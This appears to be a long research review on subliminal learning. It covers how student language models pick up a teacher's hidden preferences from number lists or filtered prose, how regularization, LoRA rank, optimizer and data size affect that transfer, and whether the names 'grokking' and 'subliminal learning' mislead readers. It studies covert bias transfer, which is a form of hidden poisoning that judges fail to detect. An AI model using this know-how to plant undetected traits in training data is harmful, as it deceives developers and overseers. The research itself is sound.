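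Tang and colleagues also retrained Pythia-160M with the same initial random weights, data order and training software version, but on different hardware. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders. Evidently, small numerical differences can accumulate during pre-training until two models set up the same way no longer provide a shared starting point. Researchers comparing seeds therefore need a retrained copy of the original as a reference, or they may attribute the effect of these differences to the random weights.

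### Experiments that found no transfer

Transfer between different models often fails. Among Pythia models with different random weights and the same data order, lists from lion-loving teachers produced 98 exceedances in 1,800 runs, within the range expected by chance. In OLMo, three of the 15 pairings of different models showed no significant transfer. The teacher in all three had learned from the Dolma 1.7 text collection.

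Dubiński and colleagues found no evidence that a skill transferred to a student from a different model family. In their letter-counting experiment, a Qwen student had improved by about 17 percentage points. When they repeated the experiment with Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, the student reached 9.5 percent accuracy, compared with 9.3 percent for a control student and 9.8 percent for the untrained model. Training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9 percent, so it was able to learn the task.

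This result rules out an effect anywhere near as large as the one within Qwen, but not a gain of around 1 point, because chance alone could easily produce a difference that size on a 3,300-question test. Most of the effects Tang and colleagues found between different Pythia models were about that small and took thousands of runs to establish.

Feng and colleagues found transfer through number lists between different base models, but it was weak, and they consider the effect strongest with a shared base model. A small experiment can easily miss a weak effect, so the early failures with owls do not really conflict with the later successes.

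### Training on the teacher's probabilities

Students that shared the teacher's base model no longer had a consistent advantage in one set of experiments by Tang and colleagues, which used ordinary text instead of number lists. The students continued the text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. In Pythia, every student acquired more of the preference than its control, whether or not the student and teacher shared their random weights or data order.

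A preference for bears also transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of models that differed in size or family. In 13 of the 30, a teacher from a different model transmitted more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

These results are weaker evidence about subliminal learning than they look. The researchers had removed continuations that mentioned animals, but the teacher's probabilities still covered the whole vocabulary, including the word "bear". A student could learn directly from those probabilities to make "bear" more likely, and that would work between any two models with compatible vocabularies.

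Tang and colleagues excluded 43 tokens for animal names in a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Some transfer remained when teacher and student came from the same model, but almost none remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. So a shared base model seemed to matter again once the most obvious means of transfer was removed.

A similar objection applies to the transfer of preferences between model families through filtered prose, as in phantom transfer, because the prose may contain readable hints. Number lists leave much less room for hints, so Tang and colleagues' results with them are the best evidence that trait transfer does not require a shared start. Those results also show how much a shared start helps. A developer who trains a student from a different base model than the teacher's can expect much less transfer through data like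 number lists, but some may still occur.

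## Regularization in grokking and in subliminal learning

Even when the teacher and student share a base model, trait transfer depends heavily on how researchers train the student. Regularization usually strengthens transfer, and in grokking it usually makes generalization come sooner. The two phenomena may therefore share something that neither name suggests. Most of the evidence on subliminal learning comes from a 2026 dispute about whether the effect exists outside LoRA.

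### The inverted U

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is "a fragile artifact of LoRA hyperparameters and finetuning context". They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number lists, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 as well as full fine-tuning. Transfer of the teacher's preference rose with rank and then fell. When the teacher loved cats, students named the cat in 11 percent of answers at rank 2, 39 percent at rank 8 and 1 percent at rank 256. The rank that produced the most transfer differed between animals, and full fine-tuning produced none.

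In November, Feng and colleagues traced the left side of the U to the learning rate, which Nief and colleagues had kept at 0.0002 for every rank. A LoRA change is a sum of rank-1 pieces, and at the same learning rate one piece probably changes the model less than eight do. The lowest-rank students had barely moved towards the trait. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the U disappeared and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named the cat in 87 percent of answers, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student.

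The right side of the U depends on the amount of data. With 500,000 different lists, the preference for cats transferred strongly at every LoRA rank tested and under full fine-tuning. A preference for dogs needed a million lists to transfer under full fine-tuning. So calling the effect an "artifact" is wrong if that means it exists only with LoRA.

The word "fragile" is harder to dismiss. Feng and colleagues picked the learning rate that gave the most transfer, after excluding rates at which students stopped writing sensible text. This is a good way to test whether a student can acquire a preference, but a developer would more likely pick the rate with the lowest loss on held-out lists. When Feng and colleagues picked the rate that way, transfer still fell as rank rose for cats and dolphins, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred at any rank.

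Tuning also changed which animal preferences transferred. Preferences for rabbits and frogs transferred strongly at rank 1, though only within a narrow range of learning rates and in one run each. Blank and colleagues had found that these two preferences neither transferred nor responded to steering. Some traits that seemed impossible to transmit may have needed different training settings. If so, steering predicts transfer less reliably than it seemed to.

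### What survives of the June findings

Several of the June results still hold. Full fine-tuning with AdamW, the usual optimizer, has repeatedly failed to transmit a preference from about 10,000 lists. The known exception is when the teacher's preference comes from a steering vector instead of an instruction. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with such a teacher and found that full fine-tuning worked with 10,000 lists, and that transfer was about equally strong at all LoRA ranks. Regularization may therefore matter less when the lists carry a stronger signal.

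The most important surviving result is probably that transfer depends on context. Qwen's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues used this prompt when training students on a wolf-loving teacher's lists. The students named the wolf in up to 50 percent of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in at most about 13 percent without a system prompt. Other students, trained with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, named the wolf in up to 98 percent of answers with that prompt, but in at most 1 percent with Qwen's default prompt.

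But matching prompts did not guarantee transfer. With the ChatGPT prompt in both training and testing, students of a cat-loving teacher almost never named the cat. Transfer also did not require an exact match. Students of an owl-loving teacher still named the owl when the sentence about Qwen appeared at the start of the user's request instead of in the system prompt, and at most ranks they named it more often.

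Feng and colleagues used Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, so their results neither confirm nor challenge this dependence. Tang and colleagues found that preferences transferred in Pythia models with no system prompt or chat formatting. The number lists followed phrases such as "Here is a number sequence:", while the test sentences about animals did not. In Qwen, however, Nief and colleagues found that removing the chat formatting from training and tests eliminated transfer. Shared formatting is therefore not necessary in every model, though it seems to matter a lot in Qwen.

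### Whether transfer needs an adaptive optimizer

A second dispute concerns the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam and AdamW divide each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If two weights consistently have gradients of 10 and 0.01, SGD moves the first weight 1,000 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about the same amount.

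Blank and colleagues argued that subliminal learning in language models needs an adaptive optimizer. When a student trains on lists from a teacher that loves cats, the gradient has a small but consistent component that pushes the student's activations along the teacher's steering vector. A few LoRA weights have much larger gradients, which dominate the SGD steps, so this component has little effect. In their experiments, students trained with SGD reached a similarly low loss without acquiring the preference for cats.

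One of their tests suggests a weaker conclusion. They froze the 10% of weights with the largest gradients and used the same step scale for all the others, and the preference still transferred. On this evidence, adaptive steps help because they keep a few weights from dominating, and other methods may do the same.

Other researchers did get transfer with SGD. Nief and colleagues found about as much with SGD as with AdamW from 10,000 lists, a result that Blank and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce. Feng and colleagues found that the number of different lists matters. They trained rank-8 students with SGD for about 4,500 steps at a learning rate of 3, 15,000 times their rate for AdamW. SGD transmitted the preference from 100,000 different lists, but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. AdamW did transmit it from the repeated lists. SGD's need for more varied data may explain why Blank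 and colleagues saw no transfer with it, but not why Nief and colleagues did.

Tang and colleagues also got transfer with SGD from 10,000 lists, using Pythia-160M and 20 passes through the data. With LoRA, SGD worked at least as well as AdamW once SGD's learning rate was several hundred times higher. Under full fine-tuning, AdamW didn't transmit the preference at any of eight learning rates. SGD did, though less strongly than with LoRA, and its students also got considerably worse at ordinary language. AdamW damaged the model at least as much at one learning rate, so it didn't fail because it changed the model too little.

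An adaptive optimizer is therefore not necessary. SGD needs a far higher learning rate, though, and in some setups it needs more data.

### Penalties on the change

If transfer is stronger at low LoRA ranks because they restrict the change to the model, other kinds of regularization should strengthen it too. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding penalties to high-rank students that had hardly acquired the preference.

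The two main penalties used were L2, also called weight decay, and L1, which subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every weight and sets any weight smaller than that amount to zero. If L2 removes 2 percent of each weight and L1 subtracts 0.0002, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.049 under L2 and 0.0498 under L1. A weight of 0.0001 becomes 0.000098 under L2 and zero under L1.

The table shows results for students of a cat-loving teacher, each trained on 10,000 lists. Effective rank estimates how many directions the weight change is spread over, which can be far fewer than the LoRA rank allows.

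| LoRA rank | Penalty | Effective rank | Answers naming the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 4.3 | 62% |
| 128 | None | 36.6 | 0% |
| 128 | L1 | 21.0 | 80% |
| 128 | L2 | 1.4 | 78% |
| 256 | L1 | 44.8 | 71% |
| 256 | L2 | 1.6 | 79% |

Each row is a single run, but repeated runs gave similar results. With a well-chosen penalty, students at ranks 128 and 256 acquired the preference about as strongly as an unpenalized rank-8 student, or more strongly. This is good evidence that LoRA itself is not what matters.

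Penalties had less effect in full fine-tuning. In phantom transfer, where the student trains on filtered prose, an L2 penalty doubled the share of a rank-256 student's answers that named Catholicism, from 26 to 52 percent. The corresponding penalty raised a fully fine-tuned student's share only from 14 to 21 percent.

### More lists, or the same lists again

More data can also act as regularization, because it rules out solutions that fit only a few examples. Feng and colleagues found that more unique lists increased transfer at every rank, and that higher ranks needed more of them. With 10,000 lists, models with ranks of 32 and above barely acquired the preference for cats. With 500,000 lists, transfer was nearly the same at every rank they tested.

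More data usually also means more training steps, so Feng and colleagues trained some students on the same 10,000 lists 40 times, or 400,000 lists counting repeats. At the higher ranks, these students still named the cat less often than students trained twice on 25,800 different lists (about 52,000 in total), so the variety of the lists mattered more than the amount of training.

Within a few passes of the repeated training, the students could reproduce their training lists and had stopped getting better at predicting new ones, but their preference for cats kept growing slowly for the rest of the 40 passes. This late change looks a little like grokking, but it does not count as delayed generalization because in grokking the late improvement is on unseen examples of the trained task, which here would be new lists.

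The benefit of variety also depends on what the student learns from. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead of on finished lists, a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, gave about 90 percent of the transfer that 20,000 texts gave. The extra information in the probabilities probably makes up for the lack of variety.

### The two findings side by side

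A reader would not expect from the names "grokking" and "subliminal learning" that regularization matters to either finding. The table compares its role in the two.

| | Grokking | Subliminal learning |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers regularize | The weights of a small network | The change that fine-tuning makes to a pretrained model |
| Usual method | Weight decay | A low LoRA rank, or a penalty on the change |
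| Towards what | Zero, in most experiments | The pretrained weights |
| Moderate regularization | Generalization comes sooner | Transfer is stronger |
| More unique data | The delay shrinks and can disappear | Transfer is stronger, most of all at high ranks |
| Too much regularization | The network fails to learn the task | Transfer weakens |
| No explicit regularization | Many runs never generalize in the time allowed, but some do | Little transfer from small datasets, strong transfer from large ones |

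In both cases, regularization pulls the weights towards a simple reference point. For a network that starts from random weights, that point is zero, which contains nothing useful. A penalty on LoRA's added matrices also pulls them towards zero, but when the addition is zero, the model has its pretrained weights. Those weights already contain a representation of cats, and a small change may be enough to turn it into a preference.

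Feng and colleagues found several signs that too much regularization weakens transfer. In logit-linear selection, students train on pairs of existing answers, and a setting called β controls how closely they must stay to the original model. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the students' preference for owls, but raising it to 0.64 undid some or all of the gain. In phantom transfer, penalties helped only within a limited range of strengths.

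A very low rank can also be too restrictive for some traits. Feng and colleagues used a teacher that answers in French when a question contains a female name and in English otherwise. Students acquired this habit best at ranks 3 to 8 and less well at ranks 1 and 2. When the researchers simplified the teacher's own change, it needed about three directions to keep the full difference between French and English answers, whereas a preference for an animal may need only one or two.

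The result was similar in Cloud and colleagues' small digit-recognition network, where students learn from meaningless outputs on random noise. Students got better as the rank rose to about 16, then levelled off if they had enough noise images. When Feng and colleagues restricted the teacher's change to a given rank, its students stopped improving at about that rank.

### A preference for simple changes

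Feng and colleagues suggest that regularization strengthens transfer because it favours simple solutions. They argue that memorizing requires a more complex solution with every new list, while capturing the teacher's general tendencies does not. Varma and colleagues made nearly the same argument about critical dataset size in grokking.

The two arguments lead to a common hypothesis that regularized training tends to find a simple change that fits many examples at once and also has effects beyond them. In modular addition, one rotation circuit replaces thousands of memorized answers and also gets the unseen sums right. In subliminal learning, something like a steering vector adjusts the student's choice of digits in every list and also changes what the student says about animals.

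The hypothesis would explain why regularization can make a student pick up more unrelated habits, when many people would expect fewer. If an unrelated habit comes with the simplest change that fits the data, a tighter limit on how far the student can move from its original weights makes the habit more likely, until the limit rules out that change as well.

There are good reasons to doubt that the hypothesis is right, or that it explains both findings in the same way. If the preference were part of the simplest way to capture the teacher's tendencies, the students that best predict new lists should have it. This seems to hold for cats and dolphins, but for owls and dogs, the learning rates with the lowest loss on held-out lists gave hardly any transfer. In logit-linear selection, raising β to 0.64 made students better at ranking held-out pairs of answers but weakened their preference for owls.

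Another difficulty is that "simple" has several meanings. Research on grokking usually measures simplicity by the size of the weights, while LoRA limits rank. These measures can disagree about which of two matrices is simpler. A 100 by 100 matrix with a single entry of 10 and zeros elsewhere has rank 1, and its squared entries add up to 100. A 100 by 100 diagonal matrix with 0.5 in every diagonal entry has rank 100, but its squared entries add up to only 25.

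A low effective rank is evidently not required for a student model to name the cat. The rank-256 student with an L1 penalty named it in 71 percent of answers, while the unpenalized rank-128 student never did. Yet the penalized student spread its change over more directions, with an effective rank of 44.8 compared with 36.6 for the other student.

Full fine-tuning on a large dataset is an even clearer case. A student trained this way on a million lists from a teacher with a preference for owls named the owl in 86 percent of answers. The change in its weights had an effective rank of about 1,900, and the eight strongest directions in each weight matrix made up only 3 percent of the change's squared size. When Feng and colleagues kept only those directions, the student named the owl in 19 percent of answers. When they also scaled them up to the size of the original change, the figure returned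 to 86 percent. The part of the change that carries the preference may therefore be simple even when the whole change is not, but this result comes from a single student.

In grokking, the 2022 division run had no weight decay, and Prieto and colleagues got networks to grok while the weights grew. One could reply that gradient descent favours simple solutions by itself, just as one can call additional data a form of regularization. But anything that helps might then count as regularization, and no experiment could prove the hypothesis wrong. In subliminal learning, more lists also contain more evidence about the teacher, which could increase transfer even if simplicity played no role.

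Regularization can also keep a trait from spreading. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Feng and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour kept the bad behaviour narrow. A theory of simple changes would have to predict when regularization spreads a trait and when it contains one. Feng and colleagues say that testing their hypothesis directly requires a measure of how complex a trait is for a particular pretrained model. They describe their analysis of the directions in each student's change as only a first step towards such a measure.

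## How the two names have guided research and readers

In his 1976 essay "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers misled themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a procedure "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands something, even though the name does not give it that ability. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes McDermott's warning that a programmer who uses such names may mislead many people, "most prominently himself".

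"Grokking" could be a wishful mnemonic, since it makes a network sound wiser than an accuracy curve can show. "Subliminal learning" fits that description less well because it sounds alarming, not flattering. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, make a broader complaint that covers both names. They object to technical terms whose everyday meanings bring in connotations "without the need to argue for them", and to loose use of terms that already have a precise meaning. For example, "deconvolution" means reversing a mathematical operation called convolution, but deep-learning researchers use the word for a different operation. "Subliminal learning" has both problems, since psychologists already used the phrase in a strict sense.

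The case against a borrowed name has four premises:

1. Readers carry over inferences from the word's original use.
2. Some of these inferences are false of the thing named.
3. The stated definition does not cancel them.
4. Someone acts on a false inference.

If the first three premises are true, some readers end up with false beliefs, and the fourth makes this a practical problem. The second premise is true of at least one inference from each name. "Grokking" can suggest sudden understanding, but networks that learn modular addition do not find the solution all at once. "Subliminal learning" can suggest a hidden message, but nobody encoded one in the number lists. The other premises are about people, so experiments on networks cannot test them.

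McDermott relies on examples, as do Lipton and Steinhardt. Some of the clearest involve tests that AI researchers named after the skills they hoped to measure. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* lists headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading", which were about scores on particular tests. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study which found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73 percent of the questions in a reading-comprehension test based on news articles. A test's name can therefore reach newspapers without its definition. But the headlines don't show whether readers would have believed anything different if the test had had another name.

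### Crime as a beast and crime as a virus

Psychologists have tested the first premise with metaphors for crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was a "virus infecting" it, but the crime figures were identical. The students then wrote what the city should do, and most answers favoured either enforcement, such as more police, or social reform, such as better schools.

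The table shows this experiment and four follow-ups with other participants. In the last two, readers chose which of four issues to investigate instead of proposing a solution.

| Where readers met the metaphor | Answers analysed | Enforcement, "beast" readers | Enforcement, "virus" readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several words in the report | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
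| A vocabulary exercise before a report without the metaphor | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence, choice of issue | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence, choice of issue | 172 | 31% | 36% |

Changing a single word changed the answers, but only if the word described crime and came early in the report. The name of a scientific finding usually meets similar conditions, since it describes the finding and often appears in the title. Participants also seemed unaware of the influence. In the first experiment, only 3 percent named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most named the statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* reports later experiments in which the metaphor influenced even people who could not remember it.

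In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) did not find the same effect in four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and a version without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have been reinforcing the metaphor. In the largest experiment, enforcement was the first choice of 53 percent of "beast" readers, 55 percent of "virus" readers and 56 percent of "problem" readers.

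Steen and colleagues found that reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever version they read. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average preference for enforcement rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. The original experiments had no neutral version and did not ask for people's views beforehand, so they could not separate this effect from the metaphor's.

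In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that people had come to see one of the five possible answers, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated these programmes at 59 in 2011 and 37 in 2014. Steen and colleagues had counted this answer as enforcement, as the earlier studies had.

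Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with new data, for a total of 876 people. When they counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement, 54 percent of "beast" readers and 61 percent of "virus" readers favoured enforcement, the opposite of the original result. When they counted it as reform, support for enforcement was 34 percent among "beast" readers and 30 percent among "virus" readers, a difference in the same direction as the original result.

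The new ratings are a good reason to recount, but a recount after somebody else's null result is weaker evidence than a fresh test. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a fresh test, in which 521 people chose between police patrols and school reform. Of the "beast" readers, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of the "virus" readers. This weakly supports the original finding, since a test would need about 1,300 people to detect a difference of that size four times out of five. The effect was also much smaller than in 2011, when they reported that a metaphor could divide people more than party affiliation did. In the new test, the metaphor made a difference of about 8 percentage points, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 22.

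Other tests of the effect have been inconclusive. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) found the effect among 115 people when it excluded the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When those answers were included, as in the original procedure, the difference was not statistically significant. *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)* tested whether longer metaphors work better, with 354 people in one experiment and 361 in another, and found only "limited support" for an effect.

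Research on metaphor in general also suggests that its average effect is small. The meta-analysis *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* found a correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and attitude change, or about half a percent of the variation in attitudes. The correlation was 0.42 when a message about a familiar subject used a single new metaphor early on. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) found that metaphors influenced political beliefs and attitudes, but that metaphorical words had less influence than metaphorical concepts.

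The first premise is therefore probably true, but the effect may be weak. None of these experiments tested "grokking" or "subliminal learning", and most measured opinions about what to do, not beliefs about what happened. Most people already have views on crime, so someone who knows nothing about neural networks might depend more on a name than someone reading about crime would. However, the correlation of 0.42 was for familiar subjects, and most people are not familiar with training neural networks.

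A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could give readers the same summary of an experiment on modular addition, with the word "grokking" in one version and "delayed generalization" in the other. They could ask these readers whether the network changed suddenly inside and whether it could now add with a different modulus. If the effect were as large as in the 2015 experiment on crime, the test would need about 660 readers for each version.

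### What the definitions leave standing

A reader who draws a false inference from a name might still drop it on reading the definition. With "grokking", that depends on which definition the reader finds. Prakash and Martin open their paper on late-stage collapse by describing test accuracy that lags and then rises "abruptly", which makes suddenness part of the definition. In their review of earlier work, they define grokking as the "surprising delayed emergence of generalization" and don't mention an abrupt rise. A run in which accuracy rose late but gradually would fit only the second definition.

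Neither description mentions understanding, so nothing in the definition contradicts a reader who takes the name to imply it.

Definitions of subliminal learning usually describe the training data and don't mention awareness. Blank and colleagues call the teacher's outputs "semantically unrelated" to its traits. Morgulis and Hewitt write of data that "appear innocuous to human observers and other LLMs", so for them the unaware party is whoever inspects the data. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, call the data "ostensibly meaningless", which might suggest that the data do have meaning.

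The idea of a hidden message persists mostly in the words used alongside the name "subliminal learning". The subtitle of Morgulis and Hewitt's paper is "Stronger Encoding of Hidden Signals". Even *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, whose title describes the process as independent of meaning, mentions a "hidden subliminal signal" and describes biases as "encoded in the data". To a specialist, data encode a preference if it can be inferred from them statistically, but a newcomer who has just read the word "subliminal" is more likely to imagine someone writing a secret message.

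Defining only what a term covers does little to prevent such inferences. An extra sentence about what the term doesn't imply would probably help more. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper that introduced dropout, a training method, for keeping its long comparison with sexual reproduction in a section called "Motivation", so readers could tell that the comparison was not part of the evidence. Power and colleagues could likewise have stated what they meant by "grokking" and what they did not.

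### The teacher that hates cats

It is difficult to show that either name has misled anyone, but Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that other borrowed terms have. In research on fairness, words such as "discrimination" and "opportunity" often denote simple statistics of a model's predictions. Lipton and Steinhardt argue that this misinforms policymakers about how easy it is to build ethical requirements into machine learning. The most plausible example of a mistake encouraged by the name "subliminal learning" is an assumption about what passes from teacher to student.

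In the story about Vicary's cinema, the audience receives a complete instruction, "Eat Popcorn". If subliminal learning worked the same way, a student whose teacher had been told to love cats would acquire the love as well as the topic. Amjith and colleagues point out that earlier studies of preferences used only teachers that liked the thing in question. Those studies cannot show whether a student acquires the liking or just the topic.

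They therefore trained some students on number lists from teachers instructed to hate cats. The base model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which processes both text and images, and each student was trained on 100,000 examples. The table shows how often the students named a cat when asked which animal they loved or hated.

| Model | Loves cats | Hates cats |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8% | 0% |
| Student of a cat-loving teacher | 42% | 0% |
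| Student of a cat-hating teacher | 39% | 20% |

Students of cat-hating teachers were nearly as likely to say that they loved cats as students of cat-loving teachers. The 20 percent figure comes mostly from one student, which named a cat in 60 percent of its answers about hated animals, while the other two did so in less than 1 percent. Amjith and colleagues conclude that these students acquired mainly the concept of cats. If so, training may have made the students more likely to mention cats, while their love of cats came from the base model, which already named cats as loved in 8 percent of answers and never as hated.

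The teacher's attitude mattered more for other traits. When asked for their favourite colour, students of teachers that loved crimson named it in 65 percent of answers, compared with 3 percent for students of teachers that hated it. For owls, the figures were 9 and 0 percent. At least part of the attitude sometimes seems to pass to the student along with the topic.

The word "subliminal" may not be the source of the untested assumption that a teacher's attitude passes to the student unchanged. Researchers also write of "preference transfer" and of students "inheriting" a teacher's bias, and these phrases imply it more directly. Familiar wording can make a question look settled before anyone has investigated it. In this case the assumption did little lasting harm, since Amjith and colleagues needed only one more kind of teacher to test it.

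### What a short name is good for

Lipton and Steinhardt do not want to eliminate suggestive terms, and they write that a properly qualified comparison to human thought can be "a fruitful source of inspiration". The philosopher Richard Boyd defended scientific metaphors more generally in "Metaphor and Theory Change" (1979). He argued that a metaphor lets scientists refer to something they cannot yet define and prompts them to find out how far the comparison holds. Both "grokking" and "subliminal learning" began in roughly this way, as names for a surprising result whose cause was unknown.

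The names have at least accompanied good questions. If grokking looks sudden, an obvious question is whether anything changes before accuracy does, and Nanda and colleagues answered it with their progress measures. For subliminal learning, the corresponding question is what is hidden in the data and whether anyone can extract it.

Morgulis and Hewitt tested how precisely number lists record a teacher's preference. Their teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of an instruction. They took an untrained copy of the model, kept its weights fixed, and trained a single vector to make the teacher's lists more likely. This vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. They then added it to the model's activations at various strengths and had another language model summarize the answers. The summaries described the teacher's preference accurately.

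Amjith and colleagues looked for the trait in the student instead. Their method, the weight lens, uses only the base model and the changes training made to the student's weights, so it doesn't need the number lists. It finds the words these changes favour, and it identified the trait of nearly every student.

We can't know whether the names prompted any of this work. A network that suddenly starts getting unseen sums right would make people curious under any name, and so would a model that picks up a preference for owls from numbers. A short name more clearly helps by making related papers easier to find. Someone who searches for "grokking" finds work on transformers, linear classifiers and Gaussian processes that might otherwise be scattered across several fields.

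The shared name can also mislead, because those papers show the same type of curve but may not share a mechanism. Lipton and Steinhardt discuss a similar problem with "suitcase words", AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for words that pack several meanings together. They accept "artificial intelligence" as the name of a university department but warn against using such words in technical arguments. "Grokking" likewise works well as the heading for a literature, but less well in a claim such as "weight decay causes grokking", which is plausible for some of the systems under that heading and false for others.

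### Names made from the names

Another possible defence is that a borrowed word loses its old sense. Few people who talk about a computer mouse think of the animal. The words researchers have since formed from "grokking" and "subliminal" suggest that this is already happening among specialists.

Prakash and Martin divide training into "pre-grokking", "grokking" and "anti-grokking" phases, so "grokking" names a period of training. They use "peak grokking" for the point of highest test accuracy, without implying a sudden change, a delay, or understanding in any ordinary sense. At that point, the modular-addition network's weights have a pattern that their theory associates with strong overfitting, and they call the network's state "rule-based memorization". Most discussions of grokking treat learning a rule and memorizing as opposites, so "rule-based memorization" will confuse readers who believe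 that a network memorizes first and then groks.

Varma and colleagues' "ungrokking" and Prakash and Martin's "anti-grokking" both sound like the reverse of grokking, but readers cannot tell from the prefixes that ungrokking follows a switch to a smaller training set and anti-grokking does not. Prakash and Martin also call anti-grokking "late-stage generalization collapse," which is longer but describes what happens and when.

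"Subliminal steering" is easier to misread because in everyday English it would mean guiding someone without their noticing. Morgulis and Hewitt use it for a version of subliminal learning in which researchers bias the teacher with a steering vector, so "steering" refers to what happens to the teacher. The name doesn't describe the method's main advantage, its ability to transmit more complex biases. Students became more likely to produce phrases such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", though the probability stayed fairly low. Teachers given written instructions did not transmit such phrases.

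"Subliminal" has also become a label for the experimental setup in other phrases. Amjith and colleagues write that one model's preference can be "subliminally distilled" into another, and Morgulis and Hewitt call the number lists "subliminally-laden" data. The word does not refer to a threshold of perception in any of these phrases.

However, the old meanings disappear only for people who use the new ones often, and newcomers know only the old ones. The defence therefore works better as an explanation of why specialists are comfortable with the names than as evidence that the names are harmless. Changing the names now would also cause problems. Lipton and Steinhardt argue that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later papers confuse readers whether they keep the term or replace it.

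### What the rival names assume

"Delayed generalization" is the least specific alternative to "grokking", since it means only that a network generalizes late. It does not require weight decay, a circuit or a sudden rise in test accuracy, so it covers linear models as well as transformers. It also covers some gradual late rises that a definition of grokking with the word "abruptly" would exclude, so the two terms are not exact synonyms.

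But "generalization" is also ambiguous. Lipton and Steinhardt distinguish its technical meaning, success on held-back examples of the same kind, from the everyday idea of applying knowledge in a new setting. They argue that confusing the two leads people to overestimate AI systems. A network that generalizes in the technical sense on sums modulo 113 still cannot add modulo 112. Writers who replace "grokking" with "delayed generalization" avoid the reference to fiction but can still give the impression that the network learned to add in general.

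The main alternatives to the name "subliminal learning" describe how the effect works, which makes them more informative but also easier to refute. Batch normalization, a common method for training neural networks, shows the advantage of a plainer name. According to Lipton and Steinhardt, an influential paper attributed the method's benefits to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", and other papers repeated this as fact. Later work suggested that the explanation might be wrong. The method could keep its name because it only describes a procedure, whereas a name such as "covariate shift reduction" would have become doubtful along with the explanation.

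Blank and colleagues use "steering vector distillation" for any case in which a student model learns the direction that shifted its teacher's activations, and they treat subliminal learning as a special case. The name has a weakness, because anyone who uses it for subliminal learning accepts the view that a single direction accounts for most of the effect.

Blank and colleagues argued that the effect has limits, such as the need for an adaptive optimizer, but other researchers have since found exceptions. The name can still be used, because it doesn't refer to any of these limits. Some of the exceptions support the central idea, since Morgulis and Hewitt found them by steering the teacher model.

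*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* poses a more serious challenge to the name "steering vector distillation". According to its abstract, students of steered teachers imitate steering vectors, but students of teachers with written instructions do not. Blank and colleagues had found that with instructed teachers, the student's direction does closely match the teacher's. The two studies may have measured imitation differently, but if the later result holds up, the name would be a poor fit for the standard owl experiment, in which the teacher gets an instruction.

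People who use the term "non-semantic distillation" make a different claim, that the trait passes through arbitrary features of the models rather than through the meaning of the data. In one experiment that supports this claim, researchers added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, and transfer became 2.7 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.8 times as strong in a Llama model. This would be strange if the trait depended on meanings that all models share.

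The name fits filtered prose less well, because people can sometimes recognize the teacher's preference in it. Readers might also take "non-semantic" to mean that the student learns nothing meaningful, although it ends up with a preference that anyone can understand.

"Covert influence" does not commit to a mechanism. Feng and colleagues define it as a student acquiring a bias from data in which a human reader or a language model judge can find little or no trace of that bias. The term covers number lists, filtered prose and existing answers that researchers select to favour a trait. In the last case, no teacher writes anything, so "distillation" would be misleading. But "covert" suggests that somebody is hiding something, so the term shares many of the problems of "hidden message".

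Whether a dataset meets the definition also depends on how good the inspectors are. Feng and colleagues count phantom transfer as covert influence, but its filtered prose often reveals the preference, so on a strict reading those datasets do not qualify. The number lists could also fail to qualify if judges learned to use methods like the one Hu and colleagues developed for recovering a teacher's instruction. A dataset could then stop counting as covert influence because of a better detector, even though students trained on it would still acquire the same bias.
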